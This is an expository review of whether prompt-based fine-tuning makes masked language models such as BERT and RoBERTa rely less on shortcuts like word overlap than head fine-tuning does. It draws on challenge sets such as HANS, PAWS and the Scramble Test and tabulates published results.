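# Prompt-based fine-tuning and shortcut reliance in masked language models

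## The two fine-tuning methods and how shortcut reliance is measured

A masked language model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, is a neural network that learns from unlabelled text by predicting words hidden behind a placeholder, written [MASK]. It does not sort texts into categories by itself, so researchers who want a classifier train it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The two common methods are head fine-tuning and prompt-based fine-tuning. Head fine-tuning replaces the pretrained word-prediction layer with a classification head, a new set of randomly initialised layers. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the word-prediction layer and puts each input into a short text with a blank in it, where the word the model predicts for the blank stands for a class.

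Prompt-based fine-tuning drew attention mainly because it achieves good accuracy with few labelled examples. Whether it also changes what a model learns from those examples is a separate question. Training sets for language tasks usually contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label but are not what the task is about. A model that relies on shortcuts does well on test data from the same source but badly on examples where they predict the wrong label. The pretrained word-prediction layer might carry knowledge of language that makes the model rely less on shortcuts. It might also make no difference, because both methods train on the same labelled examples, with the same shortcuts.

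### Masked language modelling

The training procedure comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. It randomly picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sequence, replaces 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network predicts the original token at each chosen position from the text on both sides. It computes a vector for the position, and an output layer turns that vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, about 30,000 in BERT. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training raises the probability of the original token. BERT also places a special token, [CLS], at the start of every sequence, and a classification head usually takes the vector at that position as its input.

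Much of the work on prompting uses RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same kind. It has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 355 million parameters, according to *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021).

### One sentence pair under both methods

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open (the "neutral" label). Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, discuss this pair:

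- Premise: The president advised the doctor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor advised the president.

One could argue over "neutral" or "contradiction" here, since the doctor may have given some advice too. "Entailment" is wrong either way.

Under head fine-tuning, the input is the two sentences in a row, with [CLS] in front and a separator token between them. The network computes a vector for every token, and the head looks only at the one for [CLS]. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, write the class probabilities as

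$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W h_{\text{CLS}})_y$$

where $h_{\text{CLS}}$ is the [CLS] vector and $W$ is a matrix of random starting weights with one row per class. With three classes and vectors of length 1,024, that makes 3,072 new weights.

The classification head normally used with RoBERTa is much larger. A Hugging Face forum thread, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, reproduces the code. The [CLS] vector passes through an extra layer that maps 1,024 numbers to 1,024 numbers, then a tanh function, then the layer that scores the classes. The extra layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights and 1,024 biases, or 1,049,600 parameters. The scoring layer adds 3 × 1,024 weights and 3 biases, or 3,075, for a total of 1,052,675 new, randomly initialized parameters. A reply in the thread says the extra layer imitates BERT, which has a pretrained layer in that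 place. RoBERTa has none, because its pretraining includes no classification task. The new parameters are only about 0.3% of the model, but every prediction passes through them, so before training, the model's prediction for the president and doctor example is arbitrary.

Prompt-based fine-tuning starts from a template, a fixed text with a [MASK] in it. For inference the usual one is "premise? [MASK], hypothesis", which gives:

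> The president advised the doctor? [MASK], the doctor advised the president.

A verbaliser links each class to a word: "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral, "no" for contradiction. The model computes its vector at the [MASK] position, and the pretrained output layer scores the three words. In Gao and colleagues' notation,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_{M(y)} \cdot h_{\text{MASK}})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{M(y')} \cdot h_{\text{MASK}})}$$

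Here $M(y)$ is the word for class $y$, $w_{M(y)}$ is the pretrained weight vector for that word, and the sum runs over the three classes, so no other words in the vocabulary affect the result. Suppose the scores are 6 for "yes", 5 for "no" and 4 for "maybe". The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts "entailment". It would make the same prediction even if "however" scored far higher than all three words. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) restricts the training loss in the same way, so a training example labelled "contradiction" raises the score of "no" relative to "yes" and "maybe", without comparing it to any other word.

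Both methods update the whole network during training. But prompting adds no new weights, so a prompted model can classify before it has seen any labelled examples, which is called the zero-shot setting. A model with a randomly initialised head can't usefully classify in this setting.

In Hugging Face's code for RoBERTa, the word-prediction layer, like the head, has a dense layer and a non-linear function before the final scores. The two output stages therefore have similar structures, but their weights come from different sources. The input text also differs, since only the prompted model receives the question mark, the comma and the blank. A plain comparison of the two methods therefore changes both the source of the output weights and the input text.

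### What counts as a shortcut

The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes shortcuts as features that help on test data distributed like the training data but fail to carry over to other data. The standard example in natural language inference is the word-overlap rule, where a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

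The rule works fairly well on ordinary data. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, ranked the sentence pairs in SNLI, a large inference dataset written by crowd workers, by how many words the two sentences share. Each label covers a third of the dataset, but among the 1,000 pairs with the most overlap, 50.8% were entailments and only 8.5% were contradictions. Du and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the data was written, since a crowd worker who needs a true hypothesis can simply delete words from the premise.

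The rule gives the wrong answer for the president and the doctor. Kavumba and colleagues contrast that pair with one that has the same hypothesis but the premise "The president was advised by the doctor", from which the hypothesis does follow. The overlap is complete in both pairs, so a model that relies on overlap alone cannot tell them apart. To get both right, it has to take account of who advised whom.

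Other shortcuts involve only the hypothesis. Negation is a common one, because a hypothesis containing "not" or "never" contradicts its premise more often than chance would predict, and a model can learn this without reading the premise. The usual test for such shortcuts is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Kavumba and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Gururangan and others in which a simple text classifier trained this way reached 67% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, a similar dataset that covers several genres of text. Guessing would score about 33%.

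Researchers found early on that head-tuned models use cues of this sort. Niven and Kao showed in 2019 that BERT scored well on a test of argument comprehension largely by using the presence of words such as "not". Kavumba and colleagues recount that accuracy fell to chance when Niven and Kao neutralised the cue. The president pair could not have exposed this reliance because it contains no negation. Reliance is always on a particular feature, so a model that no longer relies on shared words may still rely on "not".

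### Three challenge sets

Testing whether a model follows the overlap rule requires cue-conflicting examples, on which the rule gives the wrong answer. Challenge sets provide many such examples, which are rare in ordinary test sets.

HANS is the most widely used of these for inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it from sentence templates. They distinguished three forms of the overlap rule, each a special case of the one before:

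- lexical overlap, where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise in any order;
- subsequence, where it is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced");
- constituent, where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept").

For each form they wrote five templates in which the hypothesis follows and five in which it does not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They chose nouns that could sensibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being odd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns they needed.

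HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear, so the output of models trained on three labels has to be converted. McCoy and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the three labels and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) instead adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction together. If a model gives "yes" (entailment) 0.45, "maybe" (neutral) 0.30 and "no" (contradiction) 0.25, its answer is "entailment" under the first method and "non-entailment" under the second. McCoy and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered, since their models nearly always put more than half the probability on one label. This may not hold for a zero-shot prompted model, which hasn't been trained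 to concentrate its probability in this way.

Every HANS pair has full word overlap, so a model that follows the overlap rule answers "entailment" for all 30,000 pairs. It gets the entailment half right and the other half wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. McCoy and colleagues' result for BERT, with a head fine-tuned on MNLI, shows how much information is lost by reporting only overall accuracy. The BERT percentages below are averages over the three forms of the rule.

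| Model | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| BERT with a head | 97% | 12% | 55% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test set but 55% on HANS, where it usually predicted "entailment" whether or not that was correct. It did so for 97% of the pairs in the half where that was right and 88% in the half where it was wrong. It got every pair that swaps subject and object, as the president pair does, wrong.

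Accuracy on the non-entailment half is not enough by itself either, because a model can raise it just by predicting "non-entailment" more often, which lowers accuracy on the entailment half. A gain on one half shows that the model has got better at telling the two kinds of pair apart only if it exceeds any loss on the other. The entailment half also serves as a control for the style of HANS sentences, which are stilted and unlike most of MNLI. If the style alone caused a model's errors, accuracy should suffer on both halves. People recruited online did find HANS harder than MNLI, and their accuracy was 75% on the entailment half and 77% on the non-entailment half.

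PAWS does the same job for paraphrase detection, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it from Wikipedia sentences and Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 pairs of real questions. A program tagged each word by its grammatical role and each name by its type, then swapped words that had the same tag, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scored the results to filter out unnatural sentences. For the Wikipedia part, they added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, which mostly yields true paraphrases. Human raters corrected the generated sentences where needed. Five raters then judged each pair, and PAWS includes only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

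Only 31.3% of the pairs in the part of PAWS made from Quora questions are paraphrases. A model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31% there, so the 50% baseline of HANS does not apply. BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on this part of PAWS, close to the score for always answering "paraphrase". When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's PAWS score rose to 85% with no loss on QQP. BERT was capable of using word order, but its original training data rarely required it.

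The Scramble Test is the simplest of the three. Dasgupta and colleagues generated it from comparisons of the form "X is more Y than Z", with a vocabulary close to SNLI's. It has three types of 14,670 pairs each. In the "same" type, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" is paired once with itself (entailment) and once with "The man is more cheerful than the woman" (contradiction). In the other two types, the difference between entailment and contradiction depends on "less" or "not". A model that uses only which words occur, and ignores their order, cannot do better than chance. Utama and colleagues use only the "same" type, the one relevant to word overlap.

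This test has a weakness that HANS lacks. In the "same" type, the entailed hypothesis is an exact copy of the premise, so a model could pass by checking whether the two sentences are identical. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that on these items a preference for matching word order looks the same as real understanding. A low score on the contradictions is therefore more informative than a high one. McCoy and colleagues ran their head-tuned BERT on a set of short comparisons from this test, and it classified all of the entailments and 28% of the rest correctly.

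### Worst-group accuracy

When no purpose-built test set is available, researchers can divide an ordinary one into groups by label and by whether the shortcut feature is present. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 inference pairs, with full word overlap as the shortcut feature.

| Group | Pairs | Model A correct | Model B correct |
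|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, overlap | 450 | 441 (98%) | 405 (90%) |
| Entailment, no overlap | 50 | 30 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| Non-entailment, overlap | 50 | 10 (20%) | 35 (70%) |
| Non-entailment, no overlap | 450 | 432 (96%) | 405 (90%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 913 (91.3%) | 885 (88.5%) |

Model A has higher overall accuracy than Model B, but its worst-group accuracy is 20%, against 70% for Model B. Its errors are concentrated in the two groups where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. These groups make up a tenth of the data, so the errors have little effect on overall accuracy.

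The worst group is usually small, and with 50 pairs each answer changes its accuracy by two points. A group may also score badly because its items are hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so it helps to compare it with the group that has the same label but lacks the feature. Model A scores 20% on non-entailments with the feature and 96% on those without it, a gap that is hard to explain by item difficulty alone. Researchers also have to name the feature beforehand, so the table does not show shortcuts they didn't think of.

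### Reliance, out-of-distribution accuracy and resistance to edits

Papers on this subject often conflate three quantities that can change independently. Shortcut reliance is the degree to which a model's answers follow the shortcut feature when everything else stays equal. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source than the training data. Resistance to adversarial edits is how well predictions hold up under small input changes that are chosen to cause errors but don't change the correct answer. Du and colleagues treat poor out-of-distribution accuracy and weakness against adversarial edits as two separate consequences of shortcut learning. That is reasonable, but both also have other causes, so finding them does not establish that a model has learned a shortcut.

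The best evidence about reliance itself comes from items that share the feature but have different right answers, such as the two premises about the president and the doctor. The two halves of HANS apply the same idea on a large scale, and the group table above approximates it.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is weaker evidence of shortcut reliance. A model may do worse on new data because the topics are unfamiliar, the sentences longer or the annotators stricter. Du and colleagues cite a fall of more than 20% for BERT-base on such data, but it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much of the fall comes from shortcuts. A model can also score well while relying on a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any inference dataset written by crowd workers will have few counterexamples to the overlap rule. If they are right, a model could learn the rule on MNLI and score well by using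 it on SNLI. Accuracy on new data is evidence about a shortcut only if the data break the link between feature and label, which HANS was designed to do and most out-of-distribution sets were not.

Whether an adversarial edit tests shortcut reliance depends on what the edit changes. Suppose the premise is "The president was advised by the doctor" and the edit changes the hypothesis from "The doctor advised the president" to "The doctor counselled the president". The hypothesis still follows, but the overlap is no longer complete. A model that now changes its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" may well have been counting shared words. If the edit instead misspells "president" and the model goes wrong, the more likely cause is the way it splits unfamiliar strings into pieces. The first two letters of PAWS stand for "paraphrase adversaries", which is confusing because its pairs are not attacks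 in this sense. Zhang and colleagues did not search for edits that would fool a particular classifier, and swapping the words often changes the correct answer. High resistance to edits can also be misleading. A model that always answers "entailment" never changes its answer after an edit, but it is wrong about every pair in the non-entailment half of HANS.

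## Few-shot learning and the expectation that prompts would reduce shortcuts

Prompt-based fine-tuning became popular in 2020 and 2021 through research on few-shot learning, where a model has to learn a task from a handful of labelled examples. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary test data and paid little attention to shortcuts. Others inferred from their results that prompted models should also rely less on shortcuts.

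### Pattern-Exploiting Training

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, illustrate the problem with three short reviews. The first praises a pizza, the second complains that better sushi costs half as much, and the third calls a pizza average and not worth the price. Someone who knows only the labels of the first two cannot infer the label of the third, because the task might be to separate pizza from sushi or to find reviews that mention prices. A description of the task would resolve the ambiguity, and a template can provide one in ordinary words.

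Their method, Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), has four steps:

1. Write several templates and verbalisers for the task. For MNLI, two of each give four combinations.
2. Fine-tune a separate masked language model on the labelled examples for each combination, three times with different random seeds. For MNLI this makes 12 models.
3. Let all the models score a large set of unlabelled texts, average their scores and convert the averages into probabilities. Combinations that did better on the training set before any fine-tuning get more weight.
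4. Train a final model, with an ordinary classification head, on these probabilities.

Fine-tuning on so few examples can destroy what a model learned in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Schick and Schütze therefore kept some word prediction in the training loss of step 2:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{MLM}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the loss for predicting hidden words in unlabelled text. The weight $\alpha$ is only 0.0001 because $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is usually much larger than $L_{\text{CE}}$. Adding $L_{\text{MLM}}$ helped most with ten labelled examples.

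An iterative variant, iPET, adds training rounds before the final model. In each round, each model gets a new training set, five times larger than its last, labelled by a random quarter of the other models. The procedure favours texts that those models label confidently. Starting from 100 labelled examples, the training sets grow to 500 and then 2,500.

The gains on MNLI with RoBERTa-large were considerable. The training sizes below are totals over all three classes.

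| Labelled examples | Head | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 45.6% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| 100 | 47.9% | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 85.3% | – |

These columns differ in more than prompting, because PET also uses unlabelled text and a group of models. Schick and Schütze tested the effect of the unlabelled text on one dataset, Yelp restaurant reviews, by further pretraining the head-tuned model on that text. This improved the model, but it stayed well behind PET. PET is also harder to use as evidence about shortcuts, because its final classifier has a new head and learns from prompted models but is not itself prompted.

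PET became widely known through a comparison with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that performs a task from examples in its input, without changes to its weights. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), Schick and Schütze applied PET to an ALBERT model with 223 million parameters. With 32 labelled examples per task, PET averaged 74.0 and iPET 75.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. GPT-3 averaged 71.8.

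### LM-BFF

Gao and colleagues removed the unlabelled text and the final head. Their method, LM-BFF ("better few-shot fine-tuning of language models"), directly fine-tunes one prompted model on K labelled examples per class, usually 16. They chose the settings using a development set of the same size. They repeated the experiments on five random samples of the data because results from such small sets vary a lot.

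LM-BFF can use a handwritten prompt or search for one. To find templates, it puts the label word next to a training example, leaves gaps around the word, and fills them using T5, a model pretrained to fill gaps of any length. For film reviews this produced "A [MASK] one." The method fine-tunes a model with each candidate and picks the best on the development set. It can also search for label words, starting from those that the pretrained model finds most likely in the blank for each class. Gao and colleagues warn that an unrestricted search over so few examples would tend to find spurious correlations. Even their restricted search produced "Hi" as a word for entailment on SNLI. A prompt chosen from the data can fit quirks of the sample before fine-tuning begins.

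LM-BFF's last component adds demonstrations to the input, one solved example from each class. Each example is drawn from the half of its class's training examples that are most similar to the input. At test time, LM-BFF combines the predictions from several sets of demonstrations.

The next table compares the two methods at 16 examples per class, using RoBERTa-large and handwritten prompts. This gives 32 examples for SST-2, where sentences from film reviews are classified as positive or negative, and 48 for each of the two inference datasets. The second set of results comes from *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2021), which also tested templates with no wording.

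| Method | Source | SST-2 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, zero-shot | Gao and colleagues | 83.6% | 49.5% | 50.8% |
| Head, K = 16 | Gao and colleagues | 81.4% | 48.4% | 45.8% |
| Prompt, K = 16 | Gao and colleagues | 92.7% | 77.2% | 68.3% |
| Prompt with demonstrations, K = 16 | Gao and colleagues | 92.6% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| Head, K = 16 | Logan and colleagues | 72.9% | – | 39.4% |
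| Prompt, K = 16 | Logan and colleagues | 92.6% | – | 66.5% |
| Head, all training data | Gao and colleagues | 95.0% | 92.6% | 89.8% |

The two groups' results are similar for prompting but less so for heads, which are more sensitive to the sample and the training settings. In both sets of results, the head-tuned model did worse than the prompted model did without any training. On MNLI, the head-tuned model's accuracy was not far above the 33% expected from guessing. This makes it difficult to compare shortcut reliance at K = 16, since a model that has barely learned the task may not have learned its shortcuts either.

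### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush wanted to isolate the contribution of the prompt, so they trained RoBERTa-large with a head and with a prompt under the same conditions. They started from 10 examples and went up to the full training set, with four runs at every size and 1,892 runs in all. This gave them two curves of accuracy against training-set size for each task. They then measured the average horizontal distance between the curves over the range of accuracies that both methods reached:

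$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_2 - a_1}\int_{a_1}^{a_2}\big(n_{\text{head}}(a) - n_{\text{prompt}}(a)\big)\,da$$

In this formula, $n(a)$ is the number of examples a method needs to reach accuracy $a$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the ends of the shared range. If the head needs 300 extra examples to reach 60% and 500 extra to reach 70%, and the gap grows steadily in between, the prompt is worth 400 examples.

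The main estimates use the best run at each size. An appendix gives the same calculation with the mean of the runs.

| Task | Best run | Mean of runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 4,526 ± 266 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 1,139 ± 285 |
| RTE (a small inference dataset) | 282 ± 34 | 72 ± 71 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 281 ± 137 | −490 ± 402 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | −424 ± 74 | 447 ± 190 |

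The advantage on MNLI and BoolQ is solid. On WSC and WiC, whether there is an advantage or a disadvantage depends on how one summarises the runs, because some runs fail badly and pull the mean down.

Le Scao and Rush also replaced the label words with random first names, which have no connection to the classes. On MNLI, the prompted model kept an advantage of 3,355 examples over the head, so the meaning of "yes", "maybe" and "no" added only about 150 examples, which is within the noise. On RTE, the model with names did slightly worse than the head. It seems that with a large enough training set, a model can learn what arbitrary label words stand for and still benefit from the rest of the setup.

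The accuracy gap between prompt-based and head fine-tuning shrinks as training data grows. An advantage of 3,500 examples matters a great deal to someone who has 500, but it is less than 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. Gao and colleagues found that LM-BFF and head fine-tuning converge on SNLI at around 256 examples per class. On SST-2, LM-BFF was already close to its ceiling with 32 examples in total. Utama and colleagues still measured a small difference at 512 per class, with median accuracies of 88.1% for the prompt and 86.5% for the head on SNLI, and 84.3% and 81.4% on MNLI. The SNLI gap had been nearly 29 points at 16 examples per class.

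### ModernBERT-Large-Instruct

Masked language models are still widely used for classification because they cost far less to run than large generative models, and most users still add a classification head to them. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, returned to the word-prediction layer with a newer 395-million-parameter model, ModernBERT-Large. They first trained it on 20 million examples from FLAN, a collection of many language tasks written as instructions, using only examples whose answer is a single token. The trained model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, receives an instruction, a text and a list of possible answers, then fills in a blank at the end with its answer, which may be just the letter of an option.

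After fine-tuning on the full training data of seven classification tasks, Clavié and colleagues' model, which keeps its word-prediction layer, averaged 84.67%, against 84.39% for ModernBERT-Large with a classification head. Nearly all of this difference comes from one task, a five-way rating of film reviews, where the scores were 61.13% and 59.28%. The model with a head was also not trained on FLAN, so the small lead may not come from the output layer. The comparison does show that keeping the word-prediction layer need not reduce accuracy when data is plentiful. Clavié and colleagues left few-shot fine-tuning for later work, and the seven tasks use ordinary test sets that do not separate shortcut use from understanding.

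Findings from one masked language model may not generalise to another. After the same instruction training, RoBERTa-large had a zero-shot average of 26.4% on four test sets, compared with 47.8% for ModernBERT-Large.

### The argument for fewer shortcuts

Kavumba and colleagues, who tested the expectation and found that prompted models mostly failed to meet it, spell out the reasoning behind it. Utama and colleagues add a point about linguistic knowledge. Together their arguments run roughly as follows:

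1. A model learns the quirks of a dataset from its labelled examples, so a smaller training set offers less opportunity to learn them.
2. A new head starts from random weights and needs many labelled examples. A prompted model has no new weights and can manage with few.
3. Pretraining has already given the model a good deal of linguistic knowledge, which head-tuned models often fail to use when two sentences share many words.
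4. Prompting keeps the task close to pretraining, so fine-tuning should preserve this knowledge and make use of it.

If all this holds, a few-shot prompted model should rely less on shortcuts than a head-tuned model trained on a large dataset.

The argument about the number of examples applies equally to models fine-tuned without prompts. A head-tuned model trained on 48 sentence pairs sees the same quirks in the data as a prompted model trained on the same pairs. Prompting only makes such a small training set worth using. If a prompted model trained on 48 pairs used fewer shortcuts than a head-tuned model trained on all of MNLI, the smaller training set might fully explain the difference.

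The reasoning about pretrained knowledge does concern prompts, but adding no new parameters does not guarantee that this knowledge survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still changes all the existing parameters, and nothing in the method protects those that encode grammar. Schick and Schütze were concerned enough about forgetting to add a second loss to counter it, but LM-BFF's training has no such safeguard.

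### What a handful of examples can rule out

Small training sets may also not be safer. Training discourages a shortcut only if some examples contradict it, and a handful of examples may contain none that do. McCoy and colleagues found that, among MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, the overlap rule gives the right label for 2,158 and the wrong one for 261. These counts can be used to calculate how many such pairs a random sample would contain on average.

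| Training pairs | Supporting the rule | Contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (K = 16) | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1,536 (K = 512) | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 392,702 (all) | 2,158 | 261 |

About 97% of samples of 48 pairs contain no counterexample. But about three quarters contain no pair with complete overlap, which partly supports the claim that small samples offer little opportunity to learn this shortcut. A model can still learn a looser version from them, since entailed hypotheses tend to share more words with their premises even when the overlap is incomplete. More data does not obviously help. Supporting pairs outnumber contradicting ones by about eight to one at any sample size, and 133 of the 261 counterexamples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

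*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) treats shortcut learning as a case of a more general problem, in which the examples do not determine which task the user has in mind. The three restaurant reviews have the same problem. When the training data fit both a shortcut and the intended rule, the outcome depends on which of the two the model already tends to learn. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this tendency with training sets that fit two rules equally well, one linguistic and the other superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a" in the sentence. It found that pretraining can teach a model to prefer linguistic rules, but only with a great deal of pretraining data. The objection about missing counterexamples is therefore not decisive. A prompted model could avoid the overlap rule without training on examples where that rule fails, provided that pretraining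 has made it favour grammar over shared words and fine-tuning preserves this preference.

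## Word-overlap errors as training data grows

Utama and colleagues measured how well a prompted RoBERTa-large resists the word-overlap rule before any fine-tuning, and how much of that resistance remains after fine-tuning on more and more examples. The model's scores on all three challenge sets fell as the training set grew. With 512 examples per class, it did only slightly better than a model with a classification head.

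### Training data and scoring

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI, SNLI and QQP, and tested them on HANS, the Scramble Test and PAWS, respectively. They increased the training size K from 16 to 512, doubling it each time. At each size they drew five random samples, trained a model on each and took the median score. The learning rate and batch size were the same throughout. For MNLI and SNLI they used the usual inference template and label words. For QQP they put the blank and a comma between the two questions, and used "yes" as the label word for duplicates and "no" for the rest.

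The scores for QQP and PAWS are F1 scores instead of accuracies. For a single class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the pairs assigned to the class that belong there, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's pairs that the model finds. The figures below seem to be averages over the two classes. If so, a model that always answers "duplicate" scores about 24 on PAWS, and a coin toss about 48.

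### Prompts and heads at 512 examples per class

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt, K = 512 | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Head, K = 512 | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning the prompted model raised its in-distribution scores by 33 to 47 points and lowered its challenge scores by 8 to 22. Both methods' challenge scores were then close to those of a model that always answers "entailment" or "duplicate", which would get 50 on HANS and the Scramble Test and about 24 on PAWS.

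Utama and colleagues report that the prompted model outperforms the head-tuned model by 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0 points. These are differences between averages, each of which gives equal weight to an in-distribution score and a challenge score. On MNLI and HANS, for example, the prompted model averages 69.5 and the head-tuned model 67.0. The models compare differently when the two scores are considered separately, especially for the Scramble Test.

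| Prompt's lead over the head at K = 512 | In-distribution | Challenge set | Average, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| QQP and PAWS | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| SNLI and the Scramble Test | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The prompted model scores higher in all three comparisons, but one lead is a negligible 0.3 points, and the other two are small given that the scores are medians of five runs published without a measure of spread. The prompted model is also better at the ordinary task, so it may do better on the challenge sets simply because it has learned more from the same examples. Only a comparison of models with equal accuracy on the ordinary task can settle this.

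Head-tuned models are not a useful comparison at smaller training sizes. In Utama and colleagues' runs, they gave unstable, nearly random answers on HANS at small K. As soon as they had enough data to learn something, they answered "entailment" for almost every pair. A model that guesses gets about half of the non-entailment pairs right, far more than a prompted model that already follows the overlap rule, but only because the guessing model has not yet learned the task.

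### What the zero-shot score measures

Utama and colleagues take the zero-shot scores as a sign that the pretrained model can ignore word overlap and that fine-tuning damages this ability. They point out that the zero-shot model did better on HANS and the Scramble Test than on ordinary data. The comparison is misleading for HANS because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. The model was 18 points above chance on MNLI but only 13 on HANS.

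A more serious worry is that the zero-shot model might rarely predict "entailment". It would then do well on the non-entailment half of HANS without distinguishing who did what to whom. Utama and colleagues make this more likely by adding the probabilities of "maybe" and "no".

The overall HANS score can rule out the simplest version of this. Let $e$ be the share of entailment pairs that the model labels "entailment" and $f$ the share of non-entailment pairs that it labels the same way. The two halves are equally large, so

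$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{e + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e-f}{2}$$

If a model predicts entailment equally rarely for both kinds of pair, $e$ equals $f$ and its accuracy is 50%. Zero-shot RoBERTa-large's accuracy of 62.6% means that $e$ is 25 points higher than $f$, so the model distinguishes the two kinds to some extent. It can't do this by counting shared words, because the overlap is complete in both halves. After fine-tuning at K = 512, the gap between $e$ and $f$ is about 10 points with a prompt and 5 with a classification head.

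This does not establish that the model uses grammar. It could instead rely on words that give away the answer in some HANS templates, such as "if" or "or" before a clause that does not follow. But the zero-shot model did best on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, which includes the subject–object swaps, so such words probably do not explain the whole result.

The other two challenge sets are weaker evidence. A model can beat chance on the Scramble Test just by noticing which pairs are exact copies. On PAWS, the zero-shot score of 51.8 is barely above chance. The fall to 29.6 shows that the model learned to answer "duplicate" when the words match, but it had little understanding of the task before fine-tuning.

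In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) repeated the MNLI experiment with BERT, using the same template and label words, and reported accuracy on each half of HANS. The last column below is the gap between $e$ and $f$.

| BERT with a prompt | MNLI | HANS, entailment half | HANS, non-entailment half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% | 10.6 |
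| K = 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% | 7.6 |
| K = 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% | 1.6 |
| K = 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| K = 512 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

Zero-shot BERT readily answers "entailment" but barely distinguishes the two halves. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning and not from pretraining. The preference for "entailment" clearly arises in fine-tuning, but zero-shot BERT is so close to guessing that its answers give little evidence of which features pretraining has led it to favour.

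With 32 examples per class, 96 pairs in all, BERT already predicted "entailment" for nearly every HANS pair, while its MNLI accuracy had risen by only five points. It seems to have learned to connect word overlap with entailment before it learned much else about the task. It was not simply predicting "entailment" for every input, since that would give an accuracy of about a third on MNLI.

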